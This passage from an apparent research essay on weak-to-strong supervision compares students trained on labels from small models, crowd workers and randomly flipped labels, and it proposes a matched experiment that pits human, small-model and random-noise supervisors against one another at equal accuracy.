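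The score also varied little between supervisors of very different ability. The same student scored 4.78 with labels from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, 4.91 with labels from an 8-billion-parameter model, and 4.52 with labels from GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained on these preferences. If a supervisor's ability affects the score so little, similar scores for the small model and for people are not strong evidence that the model can replace people elsewhere.

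### Equal agreement, different students

Tao and Li also came close to a fair test of error structure. They randomly flipped enough of the workers' labels to match the small model's 60.6% agreement, then trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter student, which scored about 2.2 before training.

| Labels | Agreement with the workers | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 100% | 4.63 |
| Small model | 60.6% | 4.84 |
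| Random flips | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Small model, only the pairs where it disagreed | 0% | 4.01 |
| Random flips, only the flipped pairs | 0% | 1.53 |

The small model's labels and the randomly flipped labels agree with the workers equally often, but the scores of the students trained on them differ by 0.93. The last two rows show that training only on labels that contradicted the workers improved the student when the labels came from the small model and made it worse when they came from random flips.

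The small model mostly disagreed with the workers when the two replies were about equally good. On those pairs, the reply it chose scored only 0.36 less on average than the one it rejected. Random flips are just as likely to fall on pairs with a clear winner. Over all pairs, the chosen reply scored higher than the rejected one by an average of 1.52 with the workers' labels and 1.23 with the small model's. With random flips, the difference should be about (0.606 − 0.394) × 1.52, or 0.32. The small model's labels were therefore more informative about quality than the randomly flipped ones, with a score difference almost four times as large, even though both sets agreed with the workers equally often.

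Tao and Li's result is the reverse of Burns and colleagues' finding that, with linear probes, random flips did much less harm than a weak model's own mistakes. Every mistake counted equally in the linear-probe experiment, but some mattered far more than others in Tao and Li's. Their student also imitated the chosen replies before learning from the comparisons, so a flipped label could lead it to copy a bad reply.

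An experimenter therefore can't assume that random flips are easier to handle than a small model's errors, or that any method that works with a small model will also work with random flips. Which of the two does more harm depends on the task and the scoring. Tao and Li's comparison is limited because they report no variation between runs for the random flips and use the crowd workers' labels as the answer key. It shows how a small model differs from random noise when both agree equally often with those labels, but not how either differs from equally inaccurate people.

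### A matched test

None of these experiments compares all three kinds of supervisor at equal accuracy. Burns and colleagues matched the accuracy of corrupted labels to that of a small model but did not include non-expert people. Ye and colleagues used both small models and people but did not match their accuracy. A complete test would compare all three supervisors on the same task, with the same student and the same error rate.

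An experimenter could run it in five steps:

1. Choose a few thousand yes-or-no questions with known answers, on a subject that the labellers know only slightly. Give them plenty of time but no way to look up the answers. Suppose they get 70% right.
2. Fine-tune small models of several sizes on other questions from the same subject, and keep one that also gets 70% of the chosen questions right.
3. Take the correct answers and flip 30% at random. Make another set in which the flips are more common on the topics where people did worse, again with 30% wrong overall.
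4. Train copies of the same student on each set, using plain yes-or-no labels, the same settings and several runs. Train further copies on the correct answers to find the ceiling.
5. Repeat the training with two or three methods that are meant to improve on plain fine-tuning.

The labels must all be plain answers, without probabilities, because a small model's probabilities would show the student which labels are doubtful. The second set of flips would help explain any difference between people and random noise. If training on it produced the same student as training on people's labels, the topics people find hard would be enough to explain the difference. Otherwise, the particular questions people get wrong would also matter.

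With a ceiling of 90%, the capability gap would be 20 points for every supervisor. Chance would shift a student's accuracy on 2,000 test questions by about 0.9 points and its PGR by about 4 or 5 points, so the test could detect only fairly large differences between supervisors.

The experimenter could test separately whether the size of each method's gain, the ranking of the methods, and the way they fail stay the same when the supervisor changes. To compare failures, the experimenter could track accuracy during training and count how many of the supervisor's mistakes each student repeats.

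The number of people matters too. If 60 people each label 50 questions, some mistakes will be peculiar to one person, and the student can partly average those away. A single small model labels every question with the same biases. A fair comparison would match the group of people with a group of small models, or the single model with one person who labels every question.

The kind of weakness the test represents depends on which people are chosen. Burns and colleagues proposed checking their results with young children as labellers. Children lack knowledge and not just time, which would address the caveat that Ye and colleagues raise, and adults can supply the correct answers. But children may also misread questions or lose interest, and those mistakes would be weak evidence of how an attentive adult would label questions they don't understand. Adults working in an unfamiliar subject would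 be easier to recruit and more like the people who will supervise AI systems.

Even this test would cover only supervisors who label a fixed set of questions. When people judge a model's own answers, their error rate can change as the model changes, so the experimenter would have to match the supervisors again after each round of training. The fixed-question version should be affordable, since Ye and colleagues collected 1,000 written answers and about 4,000 comparisons for their human experiment.
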